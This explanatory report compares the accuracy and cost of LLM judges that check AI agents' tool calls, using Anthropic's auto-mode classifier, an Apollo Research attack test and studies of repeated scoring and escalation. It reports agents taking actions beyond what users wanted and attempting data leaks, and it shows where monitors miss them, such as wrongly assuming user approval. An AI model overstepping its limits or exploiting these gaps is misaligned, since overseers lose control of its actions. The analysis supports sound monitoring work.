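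The check has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the same model reasons about the case and decides again.

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
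| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. The 17% miss rate comes from just 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistaken. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the check would stop about 0.8 dangerous calls and 4 harmless ones per 1,000. A mistaken block does little harm here, because the agent gets the reason and can try another way.

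In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't approved overwriting the project's shared history. The relevant message was already in the checker's input, so it's not clear that more information would have helped.

When the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, the check is self-judging with a restricted view. Anthropic doesn't give separate error rates for that case, so the figures can't show whether the checker is more lenient towards calls by its own model.

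Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later compared auto mode's check with human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode.

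The most direct evidence that the checker's input matters comes from a test Anthropic ran with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then changed the checker, mainly by giving it more facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the checker caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic also added rules for handling data, so the extra information may not account for the whole improvement.

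These facts come from the surrounding program, not from the agent's explanations or web pages, so they are harder for an agent or attacker to fake. A developer could treat the vehicle ID the same way, using ordinary code to confirm that it appears in the search results and passing only that fact to the judge. This would expose an invented ID, but not a real ID for the wrong car.

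## What does each method cost for the accuracy it buys?

Most of a guard's cost comes from reading its input. To judge one tool call, a model may read tens of thousands of tokens of requests, earlier calls and results, then write a verdict of a few hundred tokens. Each extra judge or round of debate normally means reading all of that input again.

### What judging one run costs

Providers such as OpenAI charge a separate rate for input, cached input and output tokens, and add up the results. Leaving caching aside, the cost of judging a run is

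$$C = N J R\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of tool calls, $J$ the number of judges, $R$ the number of verdicts each judge gives per call, $T$ the tokens per verdict and $p$ the price per token.

If a judge reviews each call in a run of 50 tool calls, reading 20,000 tokens and writing a 300-token verdict each time, it reads 1 million tokens and writes 15,000 over the whole run. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the reading costs $2.00 and the writing costs $0.15.

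| Arrangement | Cost per run |
|---|---|
| One judge, whether the agent's own model or another | $2.15 |
| One judge asked five times, paying for the input once | $2.75 |
| One judge asked five times, paying for the input each time | $10.75 |
| Panel of three | $6.45 |
| Three debaters, with an opening verdict and two rounds | At least $19.35 |

The debate costs more than $19.35 in practice because the debaters also read one another's verdicts. If each debater reads every earlier verdict, the total is about $20.16.

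Some providers let a developer request several outputs for one input and charge for the input only once, which makes repeated sampling the cheapest way to get more verdicts. A panel doesn't get this saving because each model has to process the record separately.

### Current prices, caching and delay

The example's prices match those of two mid-range models on sale in late 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic's *Pricing*) and GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI's price list). The next table repeats the example for cheaper and more expensive models.

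The last column assumes that the judge's record is cached. The record starts at 400 tokens and grows by 800 after each tool call, so it still averages 20,000 tokens. New text is stored once at slightly more than the normal input price, then reused at a much lower price.

| Judge | Input and output price per million tokens | One judge, no cache | One judge, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.11 | $0.02 |
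| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $2.15 | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $2.15 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $4.30 | $0.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $8.60 | $1.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $10.75 | $2.21 |

The number of judges is a poor predictor of price. Without caching, one Astra judge costs more than a panel of three mid-range models and a hundred times as much as one Luna judge.

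Caching saves around 80% or more for every model here, but only if the next check comes before the cache expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and a one-hour cache costs more to write.

A self-judge could answer in the agent's own conversation and reuse the agent's cache. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, this saves about 10 cents per run compared with a judge that keeps its own cache, a small saving given the risk of self-attribution bias.

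Once the input is cached, output becomes a large part of the bill. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cached cost would rise from $0.35 to about $1.35. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from low to max but none that turns reasoning off, so the $2.21 for Astra is probably too low.

Delay follows a different pattern from cost. If a verdict takes three seconds, one judge adds two and a half minutes to a run of 50 calls. A panel can work in parallel, so it adds only as much delay as its slowest member. In a debate, each round has to wait for the previous one to finish, so an opening verdict and two rounds add at least seven and a half minutes to the same run. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait to be processed in a batch, which suits scoring finished runs but not guarding live ones.

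### Four ways to improve a judge

Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, measured accuracy and cost together. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored four chat replies from 1 to 10 on each of 1,753 examples, and it succeeded only if the best reply got the highest score with no tie. Lail tried four changes:

- Repeated scoring takes the mean of eight scores for each reply.
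- Task-specific criteria add one sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid.
- Calibration shows the judge another example that already has a score.
- Escalation starts with the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and relies more on the full model where mini's scores vary.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
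| With a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| With a calibration example (best version) | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| Mean of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Mean of eight scores, with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, mean of eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, mean of eight scores, with a criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Escalation, averaging at most two full-model scores | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Escalation, blending eight scores from each model | 80.2% | 6.1 |

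The criterion is the best value, since it costs almost nothing and still improves accuracy after repeated scoring. Calibration stopped helping once the judge gave eight scores. The small model with eight scores and a criterion was as accurate as the large model with eight scores, at about a quarter of the cost.

Escalation did badly because variation in a judge's scores was a poor sign of error, with a correlation of only −0.13 between variation and correctness. The cheaper version's listed cost of 1.6 seems to leave out the eight mini-model scores that decide where to escalate, and including them would bring it to about 2.8. The blended version costs more than eight full-model scores and was less accurate, at 80.2% against 81.5%, but its result comes from only about 343 test examples, so the two could be equally accurate.

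The gain of almost 10 points from repeated scoring depends heavily on the benchmark's rule that every tie counts as a failure. Single scores produced 353 ties, while mean scores produced only 77. If most of these ties were between the best reply and one other, breaking them with a coin flip would give an accuracy of about 82% for single scores and 84% for the mean of eight scores. The gain would then be about 2 points, or somewhat more if many ties involved three or four replies. A guard that approves or blocks a single call has no such ties, so it would probably gain much less than 10 points from repetition.

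The costs don't transfer directly either. Lail's judge read about 576 tokens per score, and output made up more than half of the bill. Eight scores therefore cost five times as much as one, even though the input is counted only once in the study's estimates. In the example with 20,000 tokens of context, eight verdicts with shared input would cost $3.20, or 1.5 times as much as one verdict. Without shared input or caching, they would cost eight times as much as one verdict.

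### Repeating, criticising or revising a whole run

Repeating an agent's whole run costs more than repeating a verdict because the agent has to call its tools and read their results again. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared ways of using extra tokens on agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents answered questions using Wikipedia (HotpotQA), checked claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) and solved school maths problems with a calculator (GSM8K).

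The baseline was a single run. Voting took the most common answer from three runs. Synthesis also used three runs, but the model read all of them and wrote a final answer. In answer revision, the model reread one finished run and could change the answer without calling any more tools. In Reflexion, the model criticised each run and planned another attempt, up to seven times. The table gives accuracy, with token use relative to the single run in brackets.

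| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.3% (1.0) | 62.2% (1.0) | 75.7% (1.0) |
| Voting | 44.4% (3.0) | 63.3% (3.1) | 79.2% (3.1) |
| Synthesis | 42.8% (3.9) | 66.7% (4.3) | 87.7% (3.8) |
| Answer revision | 39.2% (1.4) | 63.7% (1.7) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| Reflexion | 46.0% (5.1) | 78.4% (5.3) | 84.7% (1.5) |

Simhadri points out that Reflexion's results are too optimistic because the program used the correct answers to decide when to stop. An agent that picked one of FEVER's three labels at random would reach 94% accuracy if it had seven attempts and stopped as soon as it was right. A deployed agent has no answer key, so its accuracy would be lower and it might keep revising a correct answer.

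Answer revision, a form of self-judging, used about 10,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer on maths and about 360,000 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA gain of 0.9 points was also smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. The difference may be because the finished record of a maths problem contains everything needed to find a mistake, whereas an agent that never found the right Wikipedia page can't correct its answer by rereading its record.

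Simhadri concludes that repeated runs help more when reasoning is the main difficulty, because runs that depend on search tend to retrieve the same evidence and repeat the same errors. The synthesis results support this, but the voting results don't, since voting gained 6.1 points on HotpotQA and only 3.5 on maths. The large gains on maths came from the methods in which the model reread its work. Some of those gains may have come from correcting easy mistakes, because 75.7% is a low score for this model on school maths, barely above what PaLM-540B reached by voting in 2022.

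### Asking a second model only when the first is unsure

A developer can save money by using a cheap check for every call and an expensive one only for doubtful cases. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested a rule of this kind for detecting wrong answers to questions. The first model answers each question ten times, and a small language model estimates how far each pair of answers agrees in meaning. The rule then uses two thresholds:

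1. If the answers mostly agree, the program accepts the first model's answer.
2. If they disagree strongly, it flags the answer as wrong.
3. If they fall between the thresholds, a second model answers the question ten times too, and the program flags the first model's answer if the two models disagree too much.

The developer chooses what share of questions should fall in the middle range. When Llama-3-70B was the second model, asking it about every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. For three sets of questions, the next table shows how many had to go to Llama-3-70B to keep part of that gain.

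| Share of the gain kept | Questions sent to the second model |
|---|---|
| 70% | 40–49% |
| 80% | 52–63% |
| 90% | 65–83% |
| 95% | 72–87% |

The saving is modest, although Xue and colleagues describe this as high performance at very low cost. Sending a random 70% of the questions to the second model would keep very roughly 70% of the gain, so the rule does better than chance, but much of the second model's cost remains. The five models are also old, and none of the tests involved tool calls.

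When the second model was weaker than the first, the rule worked best if the second model decided an intermediate number of questions. A weaker model can therefore add useful information, as long as it decides only the cases where the stronger one is unsure.

The first stage also has to be cheap enough. If it costs $c_1$ per run, the second stage costs $c_2$ for all calls, and the program escalates a share $e$ of them, then the total is

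$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

This is cheaper than using the second stage for every call only if $c_1 < (1-e)\,c_2$. In the worked example, five verdicts from the agent's own model cost $2.75 with shared input. Sending 40% of the calls to a second model adds $0.86, for a total of $3.61, whereas using the second model for every call costs $2.15. With a Haiku or Luna judge as the first stage, the total falls to about $0.97, but the small judge would then decide most calls alone.

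### From two models to four

Liu escalated when different models disagreed, rather than when one model's samples did. Two open models solved each exam problem. If their answers matched, the program accepted that answer. Otherwise, it used the full panel of four and took the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Two models | Two-stage rule | Problems escalated | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
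| GSM8K | 96.1% | 97.3% | 3% | 2.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 11% | 2.2 |
| AIME-2024 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 60% | 3.2 |
| AIME-2025 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 63% | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3% | 36.9% | 70% | 3.4 |

The rule was exactly as accurate as asking all four models every time. It used 45% fewer calls on MATH-500, but only 15–20% fewer on the harder sets. These percentages count every call equally, even if one model is more expensive than another.

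The match in accuracy doesn't show that it was safe to accept answers at the first stage, because the full panel could almost never have overturned them. When two of four models agree, the other two can at best produce a tie.

By the same arithmetic, developers can easily save money on a voting panel of judges. If the first two of three judges agree, they already form a majority, so the program needs the third only when they disagree. In the earlier illustration, where judges had 20% errors and a correlation of 0.5, the first two would disagree on 16% of calls. The panel would then need 2.16 verdicts per call instead of 3 and cost $4.64 per run instead of $6.45, with the same final verdicts. Disputed calls would take somewhat longer.

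### Errors that never reach the second stage

None of these rules escalates a mistake on which the first stage agrees. In the three-judge illustration, the majority is wrong on 18.4% of calls. The first two judges are both wrong on 12% of calls, so about two thirds of the panel's mistakes never reach the third judge. Even a perfect third judge would leave that 12% uncorrected. A rule based on one model's samples also misses mistakes this way, since a model repeats some of its mistakes in every sample.

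On GSM8K, Liu's panel of four models got 2.7% of the problems wrong, and on 1.4% all four gave the same wrong answer. About half of the panel's errors were therefore unanimous, so no rule based on agreement could flag them. The share was about a quarter on MMLU-Pro and a tenth on MATH-500. On one GPQA Diamond physics question, all four models counted a particle's revolutions the same way and answered 2,500, while the answer key gives 3,536.

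A developer can reduce the problem by escalating calls that could cause harm as well as those the judges are uncertain about. If only 5 of the 50 calls in a run can spend money, delete data or contact someone, a panel of three for those calls costs about $0.65. The three-way debate would cost about $1.94, which is still less than one judge for all 50 calls. The program can recognise such calls from the tool's name, so they are checked even when a judge is wrongly confident.

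The developer can also send a random sample of approved calls to the second stage. Checking one approval in 20 with a second mid-range model adds about $0.11 per run. If that model flags 10 of 1,000 sampled approvals and a person confirms that 6 of those calls were bad, at least 0.6% of the sampled approvals were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the second model can miss the same bad calls as the first.
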